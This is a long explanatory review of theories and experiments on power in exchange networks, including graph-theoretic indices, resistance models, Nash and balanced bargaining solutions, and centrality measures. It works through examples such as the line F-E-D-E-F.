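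In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) predicted that people would use power less in exchanges of favours than in the negotiated deals that most experiments study. Dijkstra adds that deals outside the laboratory often affect people who take no part in them. For example, a union negotiator settles wages for all the members, and a person who shops for a family spends money that the others can no longer use. In the standard experiment, a deal has no such direct effects, although it can leave a third person without a partner.

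Laboratory networks are also small. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) examines larger ones theoretically and identifies two features that make strong power more likely: actors with only one possible partner, and the absence of triangles, meaning that an actor's partners cannot deal with each other. If suppliers who all sell to one large buyer can also trade among themselves, the buyer has less power over them than the number of suppliers would suggest.

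## Which sociological theory best predicts who gains?

Several theories can explain why the Es earn most in the line F-E-D-E-F. In small weak-power networks, where the favoured positions gain only a little, a model called GPI-R is the most accurate. It derives each actor's share from the actor's chance of getting a deal, and in a comparison across eight networks its predictions were off by an average of about half a point out of 24. This accuracy is good evidence that the risk of exclusion matters, but much weaker evidence for the model's account of how people bargain.

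### What the network would lose

Cook and her colleagues explained the Es' advantage by how much the whole network would lose without them. To measure this loss, which they called *vulnerability*, an analyst calculates the most points the network can yield in one round, then removes one position at a time and recalculates. The position whose removal lowers the total most should have the most power.

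The line F-E-D-E-F can yield 48 points from two deals, leaving aside the extra 8-point lines in the original experiment. Removing D leaves two pairs, which can still make two deals. Removing an F also makes no difference, because the other four positions can pair off. But removing an E leaves its F with nobody to deal with, and the other three positions can make only one deal, so the total drops to 24. This analysis extends Emerson's idea of dependence from a single relation to a whole network.

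Vulnerability rates all four positions equally in the line of four, A-B-C-D, although the middle actors earn about 14 points in their deals with the ends. Removing B leaves A without a partner and cuts the total from 48 points to 24. Removing A also cuts it to 24, because B, C and D can make only one deal among them. In 1986 Willer showed that the procedure also gave contradictory predictions for some networks. Cook and Toshio Yamagishi later developed *equi-dependence*, the principle that partners settle where each gains equally over their best alternative.

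### Counting paths

Markovsky, Willer and Patton's graph-theoretic power index (GPI) uses only the shape of the network. To calculate it, an analyst traces paths outwards from a position, adding one for each path of odd length and subtracting one for each of even length. A one-step path leads to a partner, and a two-step path leads to a rival for that partner. A three-step path counts in the actor's favour because it leads to someone who may draw the rival away. Paths of the same length count separately only if they share nothing but their starting point.

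| Position | One step (+) | Two steps (−) | Three steps (+) | Four steps (−) | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the line of three | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| End of the line of three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or D in A-B-C-D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B or C in A-B-C-D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F in F-E-D-E-F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E in F-E-D-E-F | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D in F-E-D-E-F | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

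The E positions score 2 on the index and both their neighbours score 0, which marks a strong-power advantage. In the line of four, every position scores 1, so none has a strong-power advantage. The index ranks positions but does not predict how many points they will earn.

The score does help predict who will deal with whom. In the original version, actors seek partners with lower scores than their own or, if there are none, those whose scores exceed theirs by the least. If two connected actors don't both seek each other, the analyst deletes the line between them and rescores the remaining parts of the network.

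Seven years after the index appeared, the sociologist Noah Friedkin found a network of only five positions for which this procedure never settles on an answer. Michael Lovaglia and three colleagues, including Markovsky and Willer, describe it in the International Network for Social Network Analysis' *Connections* (1996). The positions are P, Q, two Rs and S. Q can deal with everyone, S can deal with everyone except P, and each R can deal only with Q and S. Because Q scores higher than S, the Rs should avoid Q and seek S. That leaves P and Q as an isolated pair, scoring 1 each, and S in the middle of a line of three, scoring 2. But now the Rs should prefer Q, which leaves S alone. Another round of scoring sends them back to S, and the cycle repeats.

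Lovaglia's group first proposed that weak actors do not care how much stronger a partner is, since any strong partner will eventually take nearly everything. This removed the cycle in Friedkin's network, but similar cycles appeared in other networks, and the general procedure needed seven rules for splitting networks into parts.

### Hopes, fears and the chance of a deal

Lovaglia and colleagues predicted points in weak-power networks from each position's chance of being included in a deal. They assumed that actors approach all their partners equally often, so in the line of four, the end actors have a 75 percent chance of being included and the middle actors are always included.

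They combined these chances with *exchange-resistance* theory, in which each side compares what it hopes for with what it would have if the talks failed:

Resistance = (best hope − share) / (share − result without a deal)

An actor resists an offer more as the offered share falls from the best the actor hopes for toward what the actor would have without a deal. The two partners settle where their resistances are equal.

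In GPI-R, an actor's result without a deal is 12 points times its chance of inclusion, and its best hope is 12 points more. These values are 12 and 24 for a middle actor in the line of four, and 9 and 21 for an end actor. If the middle actor takes 13.5 points, its resistance is (24 − 13.5)/(13.5 − 12), which is 7. The end actor gets 10.5, and its resistance is (21 − 10.5)/(10.5 − 9), which is also 7. The model predicts this split because the two resistances are equal. Emanuelson found that middle actors averaged 13.58 points, which is very close to the prediction.

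For a 24-point pool, an actor's predicted share simplifies to 12 points plus 6 times the difference between its own chance of a deal and its partner's.

GPI-R predicts too small a gain for the Es in the line of five. The Es always get a deal and the Fs get one 69 percent of the time, so an E should take about 13.9 points from an F, but Borch and Girard recorded 17.5 for first deals. GPI-R is meant only for weak-power networks, and the line of five counts as strong power. For strong-power networks, the theory predicts that the favoured actors will end up with nearly everything, which is well above 17.5. So neither part of the theory fits the line of five, at least over the length of an ordinary experiment.

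Friedkin's *expected value theory* also starts from exclusion, but it considers whole rounds. An analyst lists every set of deals that could complete a round and gives each set a probability. Actors who would often be left without a deal make more generous offers, and an actor's predicted earnings are its average across all the sets, weighted by those probabilities. If the three possible sets in F-E-D-E-F are equally likely, D and each F have a one-in-three chance of being left without a deal in any round, while the Es always make one.

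### The contests

According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Skvoretz and Willer ran the first experimental comparison in 1993. They tested equi-dependence, expected value theory, the core (an idea from game theory) and their own exchange-resistance theory, which did best.

Two years later Lovaglia, Skvoretz, Willer and Markovsky added new models, including GPI-R and a variant called GPI-RD, where the D stands for degree, an actor's number of possible partners. They reasoned that people with more partners than the other side would expect more, and that others would expect them to bargain harder. GPI-RD made the best predictions. But in 1997 the sociologist Peter Burke compared eight models and found that GPI-R was more accurate than GPI-RD, with an average error of 1.6 points against 2.1. Lovaglia and Willer then proposed a third version, which squares the chances of inclusion.

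Emanuelson suspected that the support for GPI-RD came from testing too few networks. The earlier analyses had covered only four, so Emanuelson used eight.

| Model | Predicted share for the middle in A-B-C-D | Average error in eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPI-R | 13.5 | 0.49 |
| GPI-RD (adds number of partners) | 14.5 | 1.11 |
| Version with squared chances | 14.6 | 1.19 |

Emanuelson checked the models against twelve kinds of deal in these networks. The observed average differed significantly from GPI-R's prediction for four of them and from each of the other models' predictions for nine.

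Emanuelson also tested the degree assumption directly, by comparing favoured positions in the same network that were equally sure of a deal but differed in their relative number of partners. The better-connected position earned significantly more in only one of three comparisons, 13.72 points against 12.91. Emanuelson also looked for an early peak in the favoured actors' earnings and found none in any of the eight networks. Such a peak would have suggested that people are impressed by the number of partners at first and later learn better. Counting partners seems to make a model's predictions worse once the model includes the risk of exclusion.

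Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, and Neuhofer and colleagues report that GPI-R came first and equi-dependence ninth. This confirmation is less independent than it appears, because much of the data was the same as in Emanuelson's earlier study and GPI-R came from Willer's own research programme. A fairer point in GPI-R's favour is that its predictions use only the shape of the network, with nothing adjusted to fit the results.

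As a baseline, a rule that predicted an even split of 12 points each would have missed by an average of 1.28 points in the 2008 comparison, placing it just below the middle of the ten theories. The best theory's error was less than a quarter of that. Several theories were therefore less accurate than a rule that ignores position, mainly because the advantages in weak-power networks are so small. Among these, equi-dependence and expected value theory often missed the exact shares but still correctly predicted in which networks the favoured actors would gain more, which an even-split rule cannot do.

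### Deals in sequence

These models predict the same split for a pair no matter when in the round they make their deal. Buskens and van de Rijt (2008), in *Sequential Power-Dependence Theory*, object that laboratory deals happen one after another, and each deal changes the network for those who remain.

In the line of four, C loses its advantage over D once A and B close a deal. If C sees this coming, it has a reason to settle with D early for slightly less. Neuhofer and colleagues explain that such anticipation should make splits more equal than the usual theories predict.

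Borch and Girard's finding that the remaining middle actor's share drops after the first deal supports the premise. It does not show that people anticipate the drop, because they may be responding only to the current network.

A sequence of deals can also increase an advantage. GPI-R's largest error in Emanuelson's study came from a network in which two favoured actors could each make two deals. If they dealt with each other first, the rest of the network split into two strong-power networks, and each of them held the strong position in one. GPI-R predicted they would take 13.3 points from their weaker partners, but they took 15.29. Emanuelson considered this network a poor test because the first deal could split it, but actors outside the laboratory often make several deals in succession.

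Buskens and van de Rijt prove that their theory, unlike most rivals, gives exactly one prediction for every network. They also report that its predictions compare well with those of established theories. The 2008 contest of ten theories did not include it, so its rank against GPI-R on the same data remains unclear.

### Does the best prediction identify the cause?

GPI-R's success depends heavily on the numbers it uses for hopes and fears. An end actor in the line of four gets nothing if it fails to make a deal, but the model assumes it would get 9 points. Dijkstra applies equal resistance to the same network with more literal values. Each actor's best hope is the full 24 points, and its result without a deal is what it would get from its best alternative. The middle actor's predicted share then rises to 14.83. Dijkstra also notes that equal resistance is mathematically identical to equal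 dependence if an actor's best hope is defined as the pool minus the partner's best alternative. The theories that came first and ninth therefore differ less in their rule for dividing the points than in the hopes and fears they assign to each side.

The rule of 12 points plus 6 times the difference in chances makes the same predictions without using the concept of resistance. The experiments support this rule for weak-power networks, but they cannot show whether people weigh hopes against fears or follow a simpler habit.

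The simple rules for raising and lowering offers may be enough to predict who gains. Bonacich (1998), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Strategies in Exchange Networks*, points out that simulations in which actors follow these rules, without calculating paths or probabilities, almost always agree with the experiments. Bonacich adds that the subjects were undergraduates new to the task. More experienced people in weak positions might follow each other's lead in making low offers, as firms sometimes avoid price wars without explicit agreement, and the same network could then produce a different distribution of power.

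Researchers' choice of networks has not helped to separate the theories. Van Assen (2003), in *An Analysis of All Networks up to Size 9*, examined 142,660 networks and found that researchers had studied only 51 of them. Simple versions of power-dependence and exchange-resistance theory gave the same classification of equal, weak or strong power for all but 301 networks. Strong-power networks made up 4 percent of the total but 43 percent of those in the literature. An experiment on a network chosen for its large inequality will usually confirm both theories.

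In an article for the International Network for Social Network Analysis, Lovaglia and colleagues proposed using a computer to generate every network of a given size and apply two theories to each, so that researchers could run experiments only where the predictions differed. Their own two methods of classifying networks, one based on paths and the other on chances of inclusion, agreed on every network of up to six positions and on the 105 seven-position networks they had checked.

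The ranking may also depend on the task. Dijkstra had isolated pairs of people either divide a fixed pool or trade goods that each valued differently. Equal resistance and equal dependence both predicted the average division of the pool. Neither predicted the average result in the most realistic trading condition, where the total gain depended on what the pair traded and one side could gain much more than the other. Only 2 percent of the deals in that condition matched equal resistance exactly, while 25 percent matched equal dependence. For an isolated pair, equal dependence means equal gains, so a preference for fairness could explain those matches. Still, equal resistance, the principle behind the leading network model, predicted these deals poorly even though the pairs were not part of a network.

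### Larger networks

Real exchange networks can have hundreds of members. To calculate the chances of inclusion, a program must consider every possible sequence of deals, and each additional position multiplies the work. Emanuelson put the practical limit at about 15 positions, and Neuhofer and colleagues give a limit of 12 for exchange theories generally. The number of possible networks also grows quickly, from 112 with six positions to 853 with seven, so researchers cannot test them one by one.

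Willer, van Assen and Emanuelson (2012) tried to divide large networks into parts small enough for existing theories to analyse. Their method, *domain analysis*, removes connections that should go unused because one or both sides can do better elsewhere. Experiments and a simulation supported the approach, but it seems to work only in sparse networks. As people gain more possible partners, fewer connections go unused, so the network becomes harder to divide. The study also found that differences in power shrink as networks become denser, so position may matter least in the networks that are hardest to analyse.

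## What division would rational bargainers reach?

In the line of four, A-B-C-D, one well-known theory of rational bargaining gives each middle actor 16 of the 24 points, and another gives each 12. In laboratory experiments, the middle actors get about 14. The theories differ on what B could get by walking away from A. Much of the work by economists and computer scientists on exchange networks deals with this question.

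### Two people and a pool

Suppose two actors can divide 24 points, and one could get 9 elsewhere while the other could get 3. Neither will take less than its outside option, so they are really bargaining over the remaining 12. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, splits that remainder equally. The first actor gets 15 and the second gets 9. For an actor with outside option d, a partner with outside option e and a pool of v:

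share = d + (v − d − e)/2

Rong and Tang (2026) note in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* that people have split the difference in this way since ancient times, and cite Aristotle. Nash's version was more general. It picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, as Chakraborty and Kearns explain in *Bargaining Solutions in a Social Network*. In the example, the gains are 6 and 6, with a product of 36, while a split of 16 and 8 would give gains of 7 and 5, with a product of 35. The two versions agree if an extra point is worth the same to both people, however many they already have.

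Two selfish people have no obvious reason to split the surplus equally. Standard economic theory allows any price that leaves both no worse off than they would be without a deal, which Wolitzky (2022), in *Bargaining and Intermediation in Networks*, calls a famous hole in the theory. The economist Ariel Rubinstein offered an answer in 1982 with a model in which two people take turns making offers and each delay makes the deal worth less to them. A person accepts any offer at least as good as waiting to make the next one. If each delay reduces the deal's value to both people by a tenth, the first to make an offer keeps about 12.6 of 24 points and the other accepts 11.4. The less value each delay removes, the closer they come to 12 each. If one person is more patient, that person gets more.

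### Stable outcomes

In a network, an actor's outside option depends on what other people are getting. *Social Exchange Networks With Distant Bargaining*, by Georgiou, Karakostas and colleagues, defines it as the most the actor could keep after offering a neighbour as much as the neighbour already earns. If B and C have 24 points to divide and C is already getting 14 from D, B would have to leave C at least 14, so B's outside option is 10.

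An outcome is *stable* if no two connected actors could both do better by dealing with each other instead. The earnings of any two connected actors then add up to at least the pool on their line. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the *core*, and Elisa Bienenstock and Phillip Bonacich proposed it as a solution for exchange networks in 1992.

In the line of three, one end always goes without a deal and earns nothing. The middle actor and that end must together earn at least 24, so the middle actor must earn all 24. If the middle actor earned only 23, the excluded end could offer 23.5 and both would gain.

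Wolitzky derives a general rule from the same reasoning. If the rest of the network can produce the full total without some actor, that actor gets nothing in any stable outcome, and everyone connected to such an actor gets a whole pool. The vulnerability analysis showed that removing any one of D and the two Fs leaves the total for F-E-D-E-F unchanged, so those three get nothing and each E gets 24. In the laboratory the Es took far less than 24, so the core correctly predicts which actors do best but greatly overestimates how much they get.

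In a triangle where each person can make one deal, no outcome is stable. Two people share 24 points and the third gets nothing, so the third can always offer one of them a better deal. To rule that out, each of the two would need to have 24 points already. This is a problem for Emerson's idea that closing a network into a triangle balances it.

The core gives no prediction for the triangle but too many for the line of four. In a stable outcome on the line, A deals with B, and C deals with D, because a deal between B and C would leave both A and D ready to offer more. Beyond that, stability requires only that B and C together earn at least 24. They could earn 12 each or 24 each, or B could earn nothing and C 24.

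### Balanced outcomes

One can choose among the stable outcomes by applying Nash's rule to every pair of partners at once. In a *balanced outcome*, the deals are stable and the two partners in each deal gain the same amount over their outside options.

Take the pool in the line of four as 1, and suppose B keeps x of its deal with A. C is in the same position as B, so C also keeps x of its deal with D. B could offer C slightly more than x and keep nearly 1 − x, so B's outside option is 1 − x. A gets 1 − x and has no one else to turn to. Equal gains require

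x − (1 − x) = 1 − x

so 3x = 2 and x = 2/3. B takes 16 of the 24 points and A takes 8. B's outside option is 8, so each gains 8 points from the deal. Nothing depends on having assumed that B and C earn the same, because Rong and Tang show that this is the only balanced outcome in the line of four.

Cook and Yamagishi's equi-dependence, published in 1992, gives the same solution. A and B would each lose 8 points if their deal fell through, so they depend on each other equally even though B earns twice as much. B begins with a power advantage and uses it until none remains, which is one way to read Emerson's remark that to use power is to lose it. The economist Sharon Rochford published an equivalent solution in 1984 for markets in which each buyer wants one item and each seller has one.

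Balance does not help in the line of three or in F-E-D-E-F, where stability already gives the favoured actors everything. It also fails to pick out a single division in some symmetrical networks. Rong and Tang show that in a ring of four people who can each deal with either neighbour, any split is balanced as long as people opposite each other get the same amount. If one opposite pair gets 20 points each and the other gets 4 each, nobody can do better by switching, because both neighbours offer the same terms.

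### When balanced outcomes exist

In 2008 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos proved that a network has a balanced outcome exactly when it has a stable one. They also gave an efficient method for finding balanced outcomes. Roughly, it solves a series of optimization problems that make the smallest margin in the network as large as possible. The margin between two actors is the amount by which their combined earnings exceed what they could get by dealing with each other.

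A stable outcome exists only if allowing half-deals, each worth half the pool, would not raise the total number of points. In a triangle, each pair could make one half-deal, producing 36 points in total, while whole deals can produce only 24, so it has no stable outcome. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2014) credits this condition to the economist Marilda Sotomayor. Networks in which every line joins a buyer to a seller always meet this condition.

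Balanced outcomes also correspond to an older idea from game theory, the *kernel*. This is roughly the set of divisions in which any two actors could each gain the same amount by joining a group that excludes the other. In markets of buyers and sellers, the balanced outcomes are exactly the kernel. In other networks, they are the stable outcomes in a closely related set called the *prekernel*. The *nucleolus* is a single division that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. It always lies in the kernel and is stable whenever a stable division exists, so it selects one balanced outcome when there are many.

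### How bargainers might find the balance

An efficient algorithm for finding balanced outcomes doesn't explain how people who know only their own neighbours would reach one. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2009) showed that they can do so through a simple process of rebalancing individual deals. Bayati and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this process. It fixes who deals with whom before anyone settles the terms, so the actors can no longer threaten to leave when they bargain. It may also take an amount of time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

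In their own model, actors keep making offers and pair off only at the end. In each round, an actor and a neighbour each work out their best offer from anyone else, then apply Nash's rule to the two figures. The new offers change everyone's alternatives, so the actors repeat the calculation.

Suppose everyone in the line of four starts out believing they have no alternatives, so all offers are 12. B now has an offer of 12 from C, so A's offer rises to 12 plus half of the remaining 12, which is 18. D likewise offers C 18. Because B and C can each get 18 from the ends, they can offer each other only 6. That weakens B's position with A, whose offer falls to 15. B and C can then offer each other 9, which raises A's offer to 16.5, and the next change lowers it to 15.75. The changes halve each time, and A's offer converges on 16.

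Bayati and colleagues proved that this process always settles, and that it reaches a balanced outcome if the network has one, although in some networks offers may swing back and forth forever unless the actors adjust gradually. If actors move halfway towards each new estimate, then within about 130 rounds every estimate differs from the figure implied by current offers by at most a tenth of the largest pool, however large the network. Working out who should deal with whom may take much longer, and the guaranteed upper limit on that time grows with the fourth power of the number of actors.

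This makes balanced outcomes more plausible in large networks, but the actors in the model simply respond to current offers instead of planning strategically, and they report their alternatives honestly. They also know their neighbours' best alternatives, which real negotiators usually try to conceal.

### Could B really leave?

Rong and Tang object that B's threat in the balanced outcome is not credible. B claims an outside option of 8 because C is earning 16 and B could match that. This claim assumes that C's earnings are fixed. But if A and B broke off talks, only the line B-C-D would remain, and any stable outcome there gives C, in the middle, everything and B nothing. A should therefore treat B's outside option as zero, the same as its own, and insist on an even split.

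They propose a *credible bargaining solution*, in which each actor's outside option is what it would earn in some stable outcome of the network without the line between the two bargainers. For networks where every pool is the same size, they prove that two actors split evenly if the network can produce its full total only by using the line between them. On other lines, any stable division qualifies. In the line of three actors, the middle one still takes everything.

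The averages that Emanuelson and Borch and Girard recorded lie near 14, halfway between the predictions of the two views of B's threat, so they favour neither. GPI-R's prediction comes closer than either. One reason may be that B can sometimes carry out the threat in the laboratory but can't count on it, since C may deal with D first.

### Taking turns to make offers

The solutions so far describe which divisions would last, but they don't specify who makes offers or when. Margarida Corominas-Bosch (2004) extended Rubinstein's bargaining game to networks of buyers and sellers. All the sellers announce prices, each buyer accepts one or rejects them all, and those who make a deal leave. If any of those left can still trade, the buyers make the next offers.

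Corominas-Bosch showed how to divide any such network into parts where sellers outnumber buyers, parts where buyers outnumber sellers, and parts where the numbers are even. In the uneven parts, the scarcer side takes everything. In the even parts, the two sides split about equally if delay reduces their payoffs only slightly. The line of four is an even part, so the middle actors should get about 12.

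The prediction for the line of three is that both end actors will accept almost any offer from the middle actor. If one end refuses a bad offer, the other will take it, and the one who refused will have nobody to deal with.

In *Bargaining in Stationary Networks* (2011), Manea studied a market that refills. Whenever two actors make a deal and leave, identical newcomers take their places. An end who refuses an offer now loses only time. Suppose that each round brings together one connected pair, chosen at random, and that either of the two is equally likely to make the offer. Whoever makes it gives the other just enough to prevent a refusal and keeps the surplus, S, which is whatever remains after both have received the value of waiting. The middle actor makes the offer in half of all rounds, and each end does so in a quarter of them. If m and e are their expected earnings and δ is the fraction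 of value that survives a round's delay:

m = δm + S/2

e = δe + S/4

Subtracting δm and δe from the two sides shows that m is twice e. As the loss from delay approaches zero, so does S, and m + e approaches 24. In the limit, the middle actor gets 16 points and an end actor gets 8. The middle actor still has an advantage, but only because it bargains twice as often.

| Theory | Middle of the line of three | Middle of the line of four |
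|---|---|---|
| Stable outcomes | 24 | Anything from 0 to 24 |
| Balanced outcome | 24 | 16 |
| Credible threats (Rong and Tang) | 24 | 12 |
| Alternating offers (Corominas-Bosch) | 24 | About 12 |
| Refilling market (Manea) | 16 | 12 |
| People in experiments | About 23 | About 14 |

The experiments on the line of three resemble Corominas-Bosch's market because a person who misses the deal earns nothing for the round. Outside the laboratory, either model may fit better. A landlord with one flat and two applicants can demand a high rent if no other flat is likely to come up before term starts. If similar flats come up every week, an applicant who refuses that rent loses only a week.

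Manea also gives an example in which the position with the most connections is weak, so counting partners is still not a reliable way to measure power under this approach.

The order of bargaining can affect the total as well as the shares. Dilip Abreu and Manea studied a version without newcomers, in which one connected pair at a time gets a chance to bargain. Bayati and colleagues report that in some networks, if actors' strategies depend only on who remains, every equilibrium wastes some of the possible gains. A stable outcome, by contrast, always produces the largest possible total.

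### Adding one connection

Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette (2005), in *Bargaining and Network Structure*, tested the alternating-offer theory by changing a network during the experiment. They began with two separate groups, a line of three in which one buyer was connected to two sellers, and a group of four with two sellers and two buyers. A pair who agreed in the first round divided 2,500 units, and the amount fell by 100 with each further round. Anyone who went without a deal received 200. Under the theory, the lone buyer should therefore have received 2,300 and each of the two sellers in that group 200, while the people in the group of four should have split about evenly.

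The experimenters then joined the two groups with one new line. In some sessions, the line connected the lone buyer to a seller in the group of four. This should have changed nothing, because the lone buyer could already get 2,300 and had no reason to offer the new contact more than 200. In other sessions, the line connected one of the two competing sellers to a buyer in the group of four. This left four sellers competing for three buyers, and any of the sellers might be left out. The theory predicted that every seller's earnings would fall to 200, including those of the two sellers in the group of four, who were not on the new line.

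The results differed sharply between the two cases, mostly in the predicted directions, and the new line affected people it did not connect. This is strong evidence for the theory, since the two networks had the same number of people and lines.

Charness and colleagues also found that people with only one connection did worse than others even where the theory predicted no difference, and that what someone would accept depended heavily on what earlier occupants of the same position had publicly received. A purely forward-looking bargainer would ignore those earlier deals, so people seem to have learned from precedent what their position was worth.

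Wolitzky summarizes laboratory tests of this model. More than 90 percent of trades took place within the first two rounds of offers, and people in evenly matched positions got about half. People who, according to the theory, should have taken everything averaged 80 to 90 percent, or 19 to 22 points out of 24. Those who should have got nothing averaged 5 to 10 percent. These averages include people who made no deal, so a person at the end of the three-person line who did make one would have received about 10 to 20 percent of it.

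### Networks of 36 people

Larger networks produced much milder splits. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) had 36 people bargain at the same time over 2 dollars per line. They played 54 games of 60 seconds each on a variety of networks, changing positions each time. Participants could see their neighbours' offers, how many connections and deals each neighbour could have, and the best offers available to those neighbours, but not the rest of the network.

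Participants made 1,271 deals. A third (423) were even splits, and the average split was about 60 to 40. The researchers compared balanced outcomes with the results from three of the networks in which each person could make only one deal. The theory predicted that anyone connected to two people who had no other partner would take nearly everything, so one side should have taken 98 percent or more in at least 30 deals. This happened in six deals, and one side took more than 90 percent in only ten.

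The short games may explain part of the gap. A person who changes position after 60 seconds has little time to be left out, learn from it and bid again. Concern for fairness may account for some of the rest.

The theory also overestimated the groups' total earnings. In a stable outcome, people make as many deals as the network allows, but these groups made only about 92 percent as many. In 36 of the 54 games, at least one connected pair could still have made a deal when time ran out. The researchers attributed more than half of the lost money to such pairs, who presumably could not agree on a split.

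The predictions about who would gain were more accurate. Two groups of people in one network looked identical on the participants' screens because they had the same number of partners, and all those partners had the same number of connections. One group's partners could also trade with people who had no other options, and that group averaged 35 percent of each deal. The other group averaged 57 percent. People therefore responded to competition they could not see, presumably because it affected the offers they received.

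Limits on the number of deals also mattered, as Patton and Willer's work would suggest. In Bayati and colleagues' extension of balanced outcomes, a person in the middle of a line of three who can make two deals has no outside option in either and should split both evenly. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid where everyone had four neighbours. People limited to one deal took 57 percent when they dealt with people who could make three. In a preliminary session with no limits, 82 percent of deals were even splits. Chakraborty and Kearns had shown that, without limits, Nash's rule gives even splits in every deal if people value each extra dollar equally, whatever the shape of the network.

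People who took longer to close their deals tended to get larger shares, with a correlation of 0.67. This fits Rubinstein's prediction that more patient bargainers get larger shares, although having good offers also makes it easier to wait.

These networks were all artificial. D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl, in *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining*, instead ran a bargaining experiment among people who already belonged to trade networks in 24 Ugandan villages. They varied whether the two bargainers learned each other's identity, because a bargainer can adjust demands to the other's number of trading partners only if he or she knows who the other is. The results partly supported their predictions about how the number of partners would affect bargaining.

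## Does being central in a network mean being powerful?

Being central helps when advantages such as news and prestige pass from neighbour to neighbour along the links. In bargaining where one deal rules out another, having well-connected neighbours is a disadvantage, because they can easily do without any one partner. This is why D, the most central position in the line F-E-D-E-F, earned less than the Es in the 1983 experiment.

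The idea that power lies at the centre came partly from experiments on communication rather than exchange. In 1948 the psychologist Alex Bavelas suggested that central people in small groups would have more influence. In later studies people could communicate only along set lines, and the most central person typically became the leader (Bonacich 1987, *Power and Centrality*). But sending a message to one neighbour in these studies didn't prevent a person from communicating with another.

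### Four kinds of centrality

*Degree* is the number of direct links a position has, and it assumes that nothing beyond those links matters. *Closeness* is higher when a position can reach everyone else in fewer steps. It assumes that things travel by the shortest route and that every extra step adds delay or a go-between. *Betweenness* is the number of pairs of other positions whose shortest route runs through a given position. It assumes that traffic keeps to shortest routes and that someone along the way can hold it up. *Eigenvector centrality* makes a position's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, which suits things like prestige that spread to neighbours and can pass through the same people more than once.

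Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, worked out the standard versions of degree, betweenness and closeness centrality. He linked degree with activity in communication, betweenness with control over it, and closeness with independence or efficiency. All three are highest for the hub of a star network, where one person has links to everyone and the others have links only to the hub, but they can rank people differently in other networks.

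| Position in F-E-D-E-F | Degree | Total steps to the others | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (top score = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.87 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |

D ranks first on every measure except degree, where it ties with the Es. None of the four measures reflects the fact that each E has a neighbour with no one else to exchange with.

In *Centrality and network flow* (2005), Borgatti classified what moves through networks by the routes it can take and how it spreads. A parcel is in one place at a time, while a rumour stays with the person who passes it on, so a centrality measure that suits parcels may be misleading for rumours. In *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, Newman objected that information need not follow shortest paths and proposed a version of betweenness that counts contributions from nearly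 all routes. This is more realistic for gossip, but it still measures traffic rather than bargaining power.

### Bonacich's measure

Bonacich proposed a single formula that covers both situations:

c = a(I − bR)⁻¹R1

R is a table with a 1 wherever two positions have a link and a 0 elsewhere. The final 1 is a column of ones, so R1 lists each position's degree. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the inverse (I − bR)⁻¹ adds the effects of indirect links. The number a only sets the scale. Bonacich chose it so that a score of 1 is roughly typical in a network of any size.

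The important term is b (β in the original), which sets how much a position's score depends on its neighbours' scores. If a is 1, each position's score is its degree plus b times the sum of its neighbours' scores. Well-connected partners therefore raise a position's score when b is positive and lower it when b is negative.

Bonacich illustrates a positive b with a chain of command in which A has one subordinate, B, and B has two. Only links to subordinates count, so B scores 2 and A scores 1 + 2b. If b is the probability that a subordinate passes an order on, A scores higher than B when that probability exceeds one half. Counting only direct subordinates would rank the head of the secretarial pool above the company president.

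For the line of five, with each letter standing for that position's score, the formula becomes three equations:

F = 1 + bE

E = 2 + b(F + D)

D = 2 + 2bE

| b | F | E | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.55 | −1.1 | 3.8 | −2.2 |

At b = 0, each position's score equals its degree. At b = 0.4, D scores highest because both its neighbours are well connected. At b = −0.5, each E subtracts 1 from F's score, and the two Es together subtract 2 from D's, so F and D both score 0. Scores of 0 subtract nothing from the Es, so the Es rank highest, as they did in the experiments.

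The formula also distinguishes the two shorter lines. With b at −0.5, the middle actor in the line of three scores 2 and its neighbours score 0. In the line of four, the middle actors score 1.2 and the ends 0.4. The gap is correctly smaller in the line of four, but the scores do not predict how many points actors earn, since the middle actors there do not earn three times as much as the ends.

A negative b has much the same effect as the alternating signs in the graph-theoretic power index, but Bonacich's formula also gives distant positions less weight and counts routes that double back on themselves.

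### Where the formula fails

Bonacich's main caution was that the measure is based only on network position, not on the value of what people offer. A supplier of insulin and a supplier of paper clips with the same pattern of links would get the same score. In Emerson's terms, the measure reflects the availability of alternatives but not how much anyone wants the goods.

In some networks, b has no effect on the ranking. The 1983 researchers also simulated a seven-position network in which D is linked to three Es and each E is linked to its own F. The degrees of D, E and F are 3, 2 and 1. Adding up the degrees of each position's neighbours gives 6, 4 and 2, double the original numbers. Counting indirect links therefore keeps the scores in the same proportion, and D ranks first whatever b is. In the simulation, however, the Es did better than D, taking 15.21 of the 24 points in exchanges with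 D and 16.97 in exchanges with their Fs.

Bonacich fixed this by counting the Fs towards the Es' scores but not the Es towards the Fs'. The Es then lead at b = −0.4, though D is still ahead at b = −0.3. He admitted that the change was ad hoc, and it is hard to see how anyone would have known to make it without the simulation results.

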